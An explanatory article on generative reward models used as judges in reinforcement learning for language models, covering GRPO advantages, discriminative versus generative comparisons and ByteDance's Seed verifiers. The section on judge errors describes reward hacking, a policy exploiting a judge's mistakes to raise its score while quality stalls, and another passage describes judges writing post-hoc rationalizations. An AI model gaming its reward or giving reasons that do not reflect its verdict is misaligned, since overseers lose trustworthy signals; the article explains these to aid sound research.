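# Generative reward models in general reinforcement learning for language models

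## What a generative reward model is and how training uses it

A generative reward model (GenRM) is a language model that judges another language model's output by writing text. The text may be a single word, such as "Yes", or several paragraphs of reasoning that end in a verdict. A training program derives a number from this text and uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. A GenRM in use is also called a judge, whether its developers trained it to judge or only prompted an ordinary chat model to do so. The older discriminative reward model, or scalar reward model, turns a prompt and a response directly into one number without writing any text.

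Developers need judges because much of what people ask of language models has no answer that a simple program can check. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in one stage of reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check. A later stage, General RL, covered more than 20 kinds of task, from following instructions about format and length to using tools and answering open-ended questions. Alibaba scored some of these tasks with rules and used models as judges for the rest.

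### One training step

Suppose a prompt asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. The policy (the language model being trained) answers it eight times. The answers differ because the model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, according to a set of probabilities. A judge then gives each response a reward, say 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. An optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same cycle, which often runs for thousands or millions of batches of prompts.

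The judge's written reasoning affects the policy update only through the numerical reward. If the judge writes two pages on why a response misstates the distance to the Sun, those pages change the update only by changing the reward.

Many systems also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from a frozen copy of itself made before this training began. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. It keeps the policy from changing too much as training raises its score.

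### Rewards from rules

Some prompts don't need a judge because a program can check the response. For math problems with a definite answer, the Chinese company DeepSeek required its model to put the final answer in a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends such rules wherever they apply, because they are hard to manipulate. In the experiments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the rule was simply that a response received a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

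Free-form answers break this scheme. A program that looks for "8.3 minutes" will reject "about 500 seconds" and "eight minutes and twenty seconds", although both are right. A programmer can add a unit converter, but the next unforeseen phrasing will need another rule. *Qwen3 Technical Report* cites such wrongly rejected answers as the reason for using a model to do part of the checking. Rules also need tidy reference answers, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out that this had limited most research on such training to narrow tasks such as math word problems, code generation and logic puzzles.

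Essays and research reports are hard to grade with rules, and not only because phrasing varies. Two good essays on the same subject may not share a sentence, so a rule cannot grade them by searching for a particular string. Rules can check word counts and headings, but not whether the argument is sound or the sources support it.

### Discriminative reward models

The established way to score such work is to learn the score from human preferences. A discriminative reward model starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The training data usually consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred response labeled.

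The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those labels to scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

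−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over all the pairs. If the preferred response scores 3 and the other scores 1, the model puts the probability of the observed preference at σ(2), about 0.88, and the loss is a small 0.13. If the preferred response scores 1 and the other scores 2, the probability is 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same loss as 3 and 1. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no meaning by itself, only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

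If the labels mark individual solutions as right or wrong, developers can instead train the model as a classifier that outputs the estimated probability that a solution is correct.

These models take little compute to run, since one pass over the text yields the score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list the usual objections. The score comes with no explanation. Training a model to output scores instead of predicting text may damage what it learned earlier and make it handle unfamiliar material less well. Scoring this way also doesn't use the model's ability to reason in writing.

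### Verdicts in words

The generative alternative comes from two papers of 2024. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, worked on the checking of mathematical solutions. They kept the language model's last layer as it was and put a question after the problem and the solution: "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to the token "Yes" as its next word:

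r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, question)

Training uses ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. Using the probability of "Yes" as the score, instead of the word itself, preserves the model's degree of confidence, so two solutions that would both get a "Yes" may score 0.95 and 0.60.

The larger change was to let the model write a rationale, its reasoning about the solution, before it answers the question. The score is then the probability of "Yes" given the rationale as well. Because the model samples its rationales, it may catch an error in one that it missed in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 32 rationales for each solution and averaged the probabilities.

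In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and takes one streaming service at $10 and two more at $10 each, with 20 percent off those two for bundling. The solution being graded overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and calculated savings of $42 instead of $34. A discriminative model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier checked it line by line, recomputed the bundle at $16 and answered "No". Its score, the probability of "Yes" averaged across rationales, was 0.0015. In another example, where the solution contained an algebra slip, the average was 0.438, which is correctly below one half but still puts substantial probability on "Yes". Because these examples were selected, they show how written reasoning can help but not how often it does.

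Good training rationales were hard to get. A model that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so selecting rationales only by whether the verdict is right lets many bad ones through. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the model that wrote the training rationales a solution with the correct final answer, which made errors easier to point out. The finished verifier was not given such a solution when it judged new answers.

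Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, applied the idea to choosing between responses. Their model reads a prompt with two responses and names the better one, either immediately or after writing a rationale. In one example, a user had asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One such model wrote that the first response named two species and the second named three. It acknowledged in its rationale that the second was more detailed, but chose the first because it followed the request. To train the model, Mahan and colleagues sampled many rationales and compared the resulting verdicts with the preferences recorded in the training data. They trained one version only on rationales that led to the right verdict, and another by contrasting those rationales with ones that led to a wrong verdict.

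Both forms remain in use, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) calls them Answer-Only and Thinking judges. A rationale makes a verdict easier to inspect, but the verdict may not be based on it. If training rewards only the final choice, a judge may pick a winner from cues such as length or style and then write reasons to fit. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this post-hoc rationalization.

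Neither of the founding papers settled how well such verdicts work as rewards. Zhang and colleagues used their verifier to pick the best of several finished solutions, which leaves the solver unchanged. In their experiments, Mahan and colleagues asked how accurate the verdicts were.

### One response or two

The two papers also use different ways of judging. Pointwise judging scores one response alone, as Zhang and colleagues' verifier does. Pairwise judging decides which of two responses is better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends pointwise models when each response needs its own score, and pairwise models when relative quality matters more.

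In the training step above, each of the eight responses needs its own reward. Pointwise judging gives this reward directly, but with pairwise judging it has to be derived from comparisons. Comparing every response with every other takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to avoid favoring whichever response comes first. Comparing each of the eight with one fixed response to the same prompt takes fewer comparisons.

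Mahan and colleagues show how such a comparison becomes a reward. Let p be the probability that response y beats the fixed response y_ref. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side can be computed from any judge that yields a probability, without a scalar model. The probability can come from the token that names the winner or from the share of votes across repeated verdicts. When the two responses are equally likely to win, p = 0.5 and the reward is 0. At p = 0.8, the reward is 1.39. A unanimous vote would make the reward infinite, so a system that counts votes has to cap the reward or use the vote share itself.

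A third option is to train on the judge's verdicts without converting them into numbers. Raychev and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt, had the judge compare them in both orders, and dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. They used the remaining pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected responses without an explicit score for either.

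### What the judge has to go on

Judges differ at least as much in the input they receive as in the form of their verdict. The simplest input is just the prompt and the response. DeepSeek's reward model worked this way on creative writing, where no correct answer exists. Judging from this input alone is harder for a factual question, such as how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, because the judge has to recall or work out the answer before it can check the policy's response.

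A reference answer removes that burden, because the judge only has to decide whether the response agrees with a known correct answer, here "8.3 minutes". *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes prompting an existing chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to do this with the response and the reference answer. A language model can match "about 500 seconds" to "8.3 minutes", so the policy need not follow a strict format.

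A reference response, unlike a reference answer, is a complete response to the same prompt, used for comparison and not guaranteed to be correct or even good. In the scheme that Mahan and colleagues describe, it may be written by a person or sampled from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The judge decides whether the new response is better than the reference response. If the reference response says sunlight takes eight days to reach Earth, a new response that says eight hours may win the comparison and still be wrong. The same response should fail when judged against a reference answer of 8.3 minutes.

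A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. A rubric for a report on solar energy might require a cost estimate, a source for each figure and a discussion of storage. A simple system could use the share of criteria met as the reward. People, another model or the judge itself can write the rubric. The judge built by Chen and colleagues writes criteria for each prompt, compares responses A and B on each criterion, allowing ties, and then names an overall winner. Liu and colleagues note that if the rubric omits an important requirement, the reward will be misleading even when the judge applies every criterion faithfully.

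Some judges can also use tools to run code or look up facts before they decide, instead of relying on memory or calculations written in prose. GenPRM, one of the systems in Liu and colleagues' survey, checks steps of mathematical reasoning partly by executing code. A judge may have more than one of these aids, such as a rubric and a search engine.

More material and longer rationales require more computation. If a judge wrote 32 rationales for each of eight responses, each prompt would require 256 judgments before the policy could be updated. Raychev and colleagues found that voting over several rationales improved accuracy modestly, but they used only one rationale for each order during policy training to save computation.

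### From rewards to updates

The most common way to turn a set of rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of the whole group of attempts at the same prompt. For each response it computes an advantage:

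advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. Training makes every token of a response more probable if the response's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, but a group of eight with rewards of 0 or 1 makes the arithmetic simpler.

| Accepted, out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
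|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If the judge accepts one of eight responses, that response's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about 2.65. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about 0.58. A lone success therefore counts more than four times as much as a success on a prompt that the policy usually gets right. If the judge accepts all eight responses or none, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

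Several accounts of GRPO say that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias and proposes leaving the division out. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the advantages in a group split seven to one as inflated compared with those in an evenly split group. In the table, only the odd one out has a larger advantage, while the advantages of the other seven shrink to 0.38. Bay and Yearick prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the size of a prompt's whole update is proportional to the standard deviation, so an even split still moves the policy most. Most of the imbalance between single responses would also remain without the division. A lone success would get 0.875 and each success in a group with six would get 0.25, a ratio of 3.5, compared with 4.6 under GRPO.

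The division also matters for judges that give graded scores. Suppose seven responses score 0.90 and one scores 0.92. The gap may be only noise in the judge, yet the top response again gets an advantage of 2.65, as if it alone had been right. This happens because GRPO uses only relative differences within a group. Raychev and colleagues saw the same effect when they used GRPO to train a judge, where a bonus that doubled every correct reward in a group cancelled out.

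### When the judge is wrong

A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts as correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A false negative is a correct answer that the judge rejects.

Because of how GRPO computes advantages, a false positive does the most harm on hard prompts. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail. An exact verifier would reject them all, and the policy would not change. If the judge accepts one, that response receives an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven are pushed down, so the policy learns only to imitate a mistake. On an easier prompt, where the judge accepts five correct responses and one wrong one, all six receive an advantage of 0.58, and the correct ones move the policy in the right direction. Even a fairly accurate judge can cause this harm. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent and independent errors,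 about a third of the groups in which all eight answers are wrong would contain at least one accepted answer.

False negatives, by contrast, do more harm on easy prompts. If the judge rejects the only correct answer to a hard prompt, the model learns nothing from that prompt. But when all eight answers to an easy prompt are correct and the judge rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, so the model is trained against a correct answer.

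If a judge's errors were random, they would mostly slow training down. But when the judge rewards a mistake, training makes the policy more likely to repeat it and be rewarded again, until a flaw that was rare before training appears in a large share of responses. This process is called reward hacking. The policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors while the true quality of its output stays flat or falls. Because the reward rises whether or not quality improves, researchers need a gold evaluator to detect reward hacking. This is a separate measure of quality that is stronger or more exact than the judge and is not used in training.

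The KL penalty offers some protection because it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that a learned reward model still scores accurately. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty, arguing that a rule-based check does not become less accurate as the policy changes. That argument does not apply to a judge, because a judge is a learned model.

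## Generative and discriminative reward models compared on the same data

To learn whether a written verdict is better than a score, researchers have to train both kinds of reward model from the same base model on the same data. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained one discriminative and one generative reward model from each of two Meta chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used labeled pairs of responses from Unified-Feedback, a public preference dataset, with 400,000 pairs in the main experiments.

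The discriminative model was a standard Bradley–Terry model. The generative model took an instruction, the prompt and both responses as input, and learned to output "A" or "B". It wrote no rationale, so written reasoning cannot account for any difference between the two models. The results below give the percentage of pairs where each model chose the preferred response.

| Base model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) |
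|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Discriminative | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 3B | Discriminative | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

On 1,000 held-out pairs from the training collection, the discriminative models led by 2.5 points at one model size and 3.0 at the other. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning, the generative models led by about 6 points at both sizes. The RewardBench result is more reliable, because with only 1,000 held-out pairs each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is large relative to a lead of 2.5.

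### Is it overfitting?

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. They argue that a capable language model overfits easily when it only has to map a response to a score. The generative model has a noisier task, since it reads an instruction and two responses in one text, and they say this pushes it to learn more general patterns.

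The loss function alone cannot be the cause, as their own derivation makes clear. Let Z_A and Z_B be the raw scores that the generative model gives to the two letters before converting them to probabilities. If only these two letters are possible, the loss for a pair in which A is better is

−log σ(Z_A − Z_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with Z_A and Z_B in place of the two rewards. A discriminative model scores each response separately, while Z_A and Z_B each depend on both responses. The generative model also keeps its original output layer. The experiment changes both things at once, so it does not show which of them helps on unfamiliar data.

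Another experiment gives the overfitting explanation mixed support. Wang and colleagues added ordinary text prediction to the discriminative model's training, a known way to make such models generalize better. This raised the 8B model's accuracy on RewardBench from 74.1 to 77.4 percent, closing about half the gap with the generative model, but lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 72.8 to 71.2 percent.

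The full GRAM method adds two steps to the plain generative model. It first trains the model to write pairs of responses to prompts, which requires no preference labels. It then trains the model on the preferences with label smoothing, which adds ε(Z_A − Z_B) to the loss. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the right letter a probability of 90 percent rather than 100. At 8B, GRAM scored 70.4 percent on familiar data and 85.1 on RewardBench, ahead of the plain discriminative model on both.

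Wang and colleagues also used the models to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The generative reward was the probability that the policy's response would beat a reference response, averaged over both orders of the pair. The policy produced the reference response by always picking its most probable next token. GPT-4 then compared the policies with a baseline system. The policy's length-adjusted win rate was 3.1 percent before reinforcement learning, 4.1 after training with the discriminative model with added text prediction, 5.8 with the plain generative model and 11.1 with GRAM. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparison with a reference response may itself have helped, in which case better generalization does not explain the whole gain.

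### Picking the best of several solutions

Other comparisons test reward models on best-of-N selection, where a policy writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. Liu and colleagues collected nine comparisons in which both kinds of reward model had the same base model. Eight use best-of-N, and one uses beam search, which scores partial solutions and extends the best ones. The first four rows below come from *Generative Verifiers* by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, and the other five from Khalifa and colleagues. The figures are percentages of problems solved, and "≈" marks values that Liu and colleagues read off published charts.

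| Task | Like the training data? | Selection | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | Yes | Best of 32 | ≈37 | 45.3 |
| GSM8K (school math) | Yes | Best of 16 | ≈91 | 93.4 |
| MATH500 (competition math) | No | Best of 32 | ≈39 | 44.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | No | Best of 32 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| MATH500 | Yes | Best of 32 | ≈80 | ≈87 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | Yes | Best of 8 | ≈30 | ≈33 |
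| MATH500 | Yes | Beam search, 16 | ≈65 | ≈68 |
| GPQA (physics) | No | Best of 32 | ≈64 | ≈73 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | No | Best of 32 | ≈62 | ≈66 |

The generative model is ahead in every row. Its average lead is 4.7 points on familiar tasks and 5.4 on unfamiliar ones, so the reversal in GRAM does not appear here. One likely reason is that these verifiers wrote out their reasoning. They also used more computation. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used 32 rationales per solution. Some of the gaps amount to very few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a 3-point gap is a single problem. Both teams were also presenting new generative verifiers, so they had more reason to tune those than the baselines.

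### Judging stories

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a generative reward model for fiction, where there is no correct answer to check. The model reads an outline, character profiles, the story so far and two possible continuations, then writes an analysis of both continuations and picks the better one. On 500 pairs labeled by professional screenwriters, the 32B version matched the screenwriters' choices 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for a Bradley–Terry model.

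The generative judge and the Bradley–Terry model both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the gap between them was similar at 7B (64.5 percent for the judge against 51.8) and 14B (66.7 against 53.2). However, their training differed. The judge first learned from about 1,400 analyses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team kept only if Gemini's verdict matched the human label with the two responses shown in either order. This step alone brought the 32B judge to 63.1 percent, and reinforcement learning on further pairs raised it to its final score. The Bradley–Terry model learned only from preference labels.

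The baseline was also very weak. It scored 54.1 percent on 500 pairs, less than two standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The study is therefore good evidence that this judge learned something about stories, but poor evidence of how well a discriminative model could do.

Li and colleagues then trained a 72B story-writing policy against each reward model, using the same optimization method. Human annotators preferred stories from the policy trained on the generative judge 62.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues credit the judge's rich feedback and explicit reasoning, but the policy received only +1 or −1 for each story, depending on whether the judge preferred it to another story from the same group.

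### Where discriminative models hold up

A well-trained discriminative model can beat most generative judges of similar size. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward, an 8B Bradley–Terry model, on five benchmarks. It averaged 76.5 percent, more than any of the six published generative judges, which ranged from 65.2 to 75.9. Its training set had 44,000 examples, while that of the strongest of the six had 2.5 million. The paper's own generative judge, Mix-GRM, reached 79.4.

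Skywork-Reward's average comes mostly from its high scores on RewardBench and its successor, where it beat even Mix-GRM. On RM-Bench it scored 72.4 percent, behind five of the six published judges. This unevenness resembles the contrast GRAM reported between familiar and unfamiliar data, but this comparison cannot confirm that result because the models differ in base model and training data.

The Mix-GRM experiments also show that the content of a judge's rationale affects its accuracy. Training a judge to cover many criteria raised its accuracy on preference from 68.2 to 69.3 percent but lowered its accuracy on questions with correct answers from 72.2 to 70.2 percent. Training it instead to solve the problem first lowered accuracy on preference to 65.9 percent and raised accuracy on correctness to 72.8 percent. Mix-GRM learned both styles, each on the kind of task it suits.

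Long inputs cause a different kind of failure. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on comparing responses to questions about texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct chose correctly 74.9 percent of the time at 4,000 tokens, 32.8 percent at 32,000 and 36.5 percent at 128,000. Qwen3-8B scored 53.9, 23.4 and 25.2 percent at the same lengths. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did not follow this pattern and reached 80.8 percent at 128,000 tokens.

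A judge with accuracy far below 50 percent on a choice between two responses is doing worse than guessing. Tang and colleagues found that judges often failed to follow the required output format, leaving no usable verdict. Some also wrote an explanation that favored one response and then chose the other. A discriminative model cannot fail in either way, because it always outputs a number and no explanation. The two discriminative models the team tested already scored well on long inputs and gained only about 2 points from extra training.

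Generative judges gained much more. To make reliable training examples, Tang and colleagues had a strong model judge the responses using only the relevant passages, then put the rest of the long text back around those passages. A second stage taught the judge to prefer explanations that agreed with the verdict. The training raised Qwen3-8B's average across lengths from 38.4 to 62.1 percent, although its score on RewardBench fell from 81.5 to 78.1.

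### What writing makes possible

None of these experiments gave the judge a reference answer or a tool, and being able to use them is much of the reason to choose a generative judge. Developers can also change what such a judge looks for by editing its instructions, and read its reasons when a verdict seems odd. DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models altogether when training DeepSeek-V4.

Discriminative models can share some of these advantages. A discriminative model can read a reference answer or a rubric along with the response, and Liu and colleagues allow for such inputs in their definition of a reward model. But a discriminative model cannot run code during a judgment or work through a rubric in writing.

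Writing also lets a judge use its own ability to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues prompted ten models (counting one model's two modes separately) to judge solutions in mathematics and programming. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. OpenAI's o3 averaged 85.4 percent as a solver and 86.9 percent as a judge of mathematics, while a 1.5B model averaged 23.9 and 56.6 percent. GPT-4o was an exception, averaging only 18.0 percent as a solver but 75.3 percent as a judge of mathematics.

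### The cost of a rationale

A judge in reinforcement learning has to write a new rationale for every response the policy samples. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides token counts for estimating how much a judge has to read and write. The paper measured Rubric-RM-8B, which assesses two responses against each criterion of a rubric before choosing one. On 1,628 chat comparisons from RewardBench, the model read about 914 tokens and wrote about 616 for each verdict.

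Suppose a policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the judge compares each with one reference response. The last column gives the corresponding number of steps for LatentGRM, Yuan and colleagues' compressed judge.

| Judging scheme | Verdicts per prompt | Tokens written per prompt | Tokens per 1,000 prompts | LatentGRM steps per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per response | 8 | 4,930 | 4.9 million | 0.55 million |
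| Both orders | 16 | 9,860 | 9.9 million | 1.1 million |
| Both orders, five votes each | 80 | 49,300 | 49 million | 5.5 million |

Mix-GRM's rationales average 731 tokens, which would raise the first row to 5,848 tokens per prompt.

Reading and writing a token take roughly the same amount of arithmetic, so writing 616 tokens adds about two thirds to the arithmetic needed to read 914. It increases the time by much more, because a model can read a whole prompt in parallel but has to write one token after another. Rubric-RM-8B took 540 seconds on eight graphics processors to produce 3,580 verdicts. At that rate, one verdict for each of the 8,000 responses in the first row would take about 20 minutes.

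LatentGRM reduces the delay by reasoning in vectors instead of text. An ordinary language model picks one token at each step and uses it as input for the next. LatentGRM takes its ten most probable tokens, blends the vectors that represent them, and uses the blend as input instead. During training, a second network compresses written evaluations into such blends, each covering about eight tokens of the evaluation. LatentGRM learns to produce the compressed sequence and then name the better response.

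In the same test, LatentGRM needed 88 seconds instead of 540, which would cut the 20 minutes to a little over 3. With five votes per comparison, it averaged 69.0 percent across eight benchmark sets, against 68.1 for Rubric-RM-8B with the same base model and training examples. However, nobody can read its reasons directly. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the blends back into text, and it recovered almost all of the judgments on individual criteria, but they measured this on blends compressed from existing written evaluations, not on those the judge produced itself.

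A simpler way to save tokens is to leave out the rationale. Yuan and colleagues trained another judge from the same base model, on the same data, to write only its verdict. With a single vote, it beat Rubric-RM-8B on three of four benchmark sets. The exception was Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, where it scored 67.2 percent against 69.8. Five votes raised its score there only to 67.4 percent, while LatentGRM reached 73.0.

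## Checking an answer against a known correct one: ByteDance's Seed verifiers

A judge that has a reference answer may still need to reason in writing before it decides. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built one judge that reasons this way and another that decides without it, and described both in *Seed1.5-Thinking*, its April 2025 report on a reasoning model of the same name.

The judges check responses to problems with known answers. ByteDance prepared about 100,000 such problems, most in mathematics and the rest in physics and chemistry. It rewrote multiple-choice questions as short-answer ones so that the policy could not earn rewards by guessing, and changed some problems to have whole-number answers, which are easier to check. It also searched for wrong reference answers, which would make even a perfect judge reject correct responses. When strong models agreed on an answer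 that differed from the reference, human experts checked the problem.

Seed-Verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. It follows human-written principles and outputs "YES" if the two answers are essentially equivalent and "NO" otherwise. Seed-Thinking-Verifier makes the same decision but writes a detailed analysis first. ByteDance trained it by treating each judgment as a problem with a checkable answer, alongside ordinary math problems.

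| Judge | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | over 99% | 99.3% |

The first column comes from training statistics, so it shows how well each judge fits the examples it learned from. The second comes from a test set labeled by people. On those 456 examples, Seed-Verifier made 79 errors and Seed-Thinking-Verifier made 3. However, ByteDance chose the examples from cases that Seed-Verifier could not handle consistently, so the gap on ordinary problems is probably much smaller. The figures also combine false positives and false negatives, which affect training differently.

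ByteDance says that written reasoning reduces three faults. The first is inconsistency. Seed-Verifier sometimes replied "YES" and sometimes "NO" when given 2^19 and 524288, which are the same number. The second is failure on unusual cases, and the third is reward hacking. ByteDance expects a verifier that reasons to be harder to hack, but it gives no measurement of this. It also acknowledges that the reasoning takes a lot of computing power. The report shows a gain in accuracy, but it does not show whether that gain leads to a better policy, because it does not compare policies trained with the two verifiers.

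### A formula and a recurrence

One of ByteDance's examples asks about sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three neighboring digits are all different. Let f(n) be the number of such sequences of length n. The reference answer defines each value from the two before it:

f(1) = 3, f(2) = 9, f(n) = 2f(n − 1) + f(n − 2)

The model being graded gave a direct formula instead:

f(n) = (3/2) × [(1 + √2)^n + (1 − √2)^n]

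A rule that compares text would reject this answer. A program that simplifies algebra could match 2^19 to 524288, but it would need a special routine here because the reference answer is a procedure, not an expression to simplify. Seed-Verifier also rejected the formula.

Although Seed-Thinking-Verifier had the correct answer, it had to carry out a short proof to check the response. It first put n = 1 and n = 2 into the formula and got 3 and 9, as required. It then substituted the formula into the recurrence to see whether the two sides matched. They do, because 1 + √2 and 1 − √2 both satisfy x² = 2x + 1, so each power of either number equals twice the previous power plus the one before that. Two sequences with the same first two values and the same recurrence are identical, so the verifier accepted the answer.

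### Short answers in many subjects

Rule-based programs miss more correct answers outside mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that these programs almost never accept a wrong math answer but recognize only 86 to 93 percent of correct ones on average, and 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. The 2025 version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, by researchers at Tencent and Soochow University, estimated that rules could check 60.3 percent of a set of school math problems and 45.4 percent of college exam questions from many subjects.

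The exam questions came from ExamQA, a Chinese collection of 638,000 questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options and translated the questions into English. The reference answers average about four words. For a question about which processes can occur in certain wheat cells under light, for example, the reference answer is "Production of ATP and [H]".

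Their judge sees the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the response, and replies "YES" or "NO" without a rationale. To find out whether such verdicts are reliable, the researchers compared two chat models with human annotators on 500 responses. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with the annotators 92.9 percent of the time and GPT-4o 93.2 percent. These figures partly reflect chance, since two graders who both reject most answers will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

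κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Qwen's κ was 0.827, which implies chance agreement of about 59 percent. Qwen agreed with people least in the applied sciences, such as medicine and agronomy, where κ was 0.726. In a smaller test on 100 responses, a majority vote over up to ten verdicts did not improve agreement, so the researchers used one verdict per response.

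*Crossing the Reward Bridge* calls a reward of 0 or 1 binary. It also tries a soft reward, similar to the score in *Generative Verifiers* but divided by the combined probability of the two verdicts:

r = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, with the rest on other tokens, the soft reward is 0.75. A binary reward would be 1 if the judge outputs "Yes". Most soft rewards are close to 0 or 1. In a sample of 3,000 soft rewards from training on math problems, 74 percent were below 0.1, 17 percent were at least 0.9, and 9 percent lay between.

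### A 7B judge

Running a 72B judge on every response takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a 7B judge to imitate it. While training a 7B policy on 40,000 questions, they sampled four responses to each and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge them. They then trained the small judge on the resulting 160,000 verdicts. Because the policy was improving throughout, the data included both weak and strong responses, with the formatting errors that occur in real training. The researchers did not reuse the 40,000 questions in the main experiments.

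They then trained new policies from Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 other questions. The table gives the percentage of 6,000 test questions that each policy answered correctly. The starting model scored 15.0 percent before this training. REINFORCE and RLOO are alternatives to GRPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Training method | Rule | 7B judge, binary reward | 7B judge, soft reward |
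|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 22.6 | 25.0 | 30.3 |

The judge beats the rule in every row, and the soft reward adds between 1.9 and 5.3 points. The gain with GRPO is large probably in part because these questions are hard for the policy. Even when the judge rejects every response in a group, their soft rewards can still differ, though the differences may be only noise.

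Binary rewards sometimes did better than soft ones. On school math, GRPO reached 64.8 percent with the 7B judge's binary rewards and 64.0 with its soft ones. The 2025 version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* also tested another training method, REINFORCE++, on the exam questions. With the 72B judge, binary rewards led to 30.3 percent and soft rewards to 28.8.

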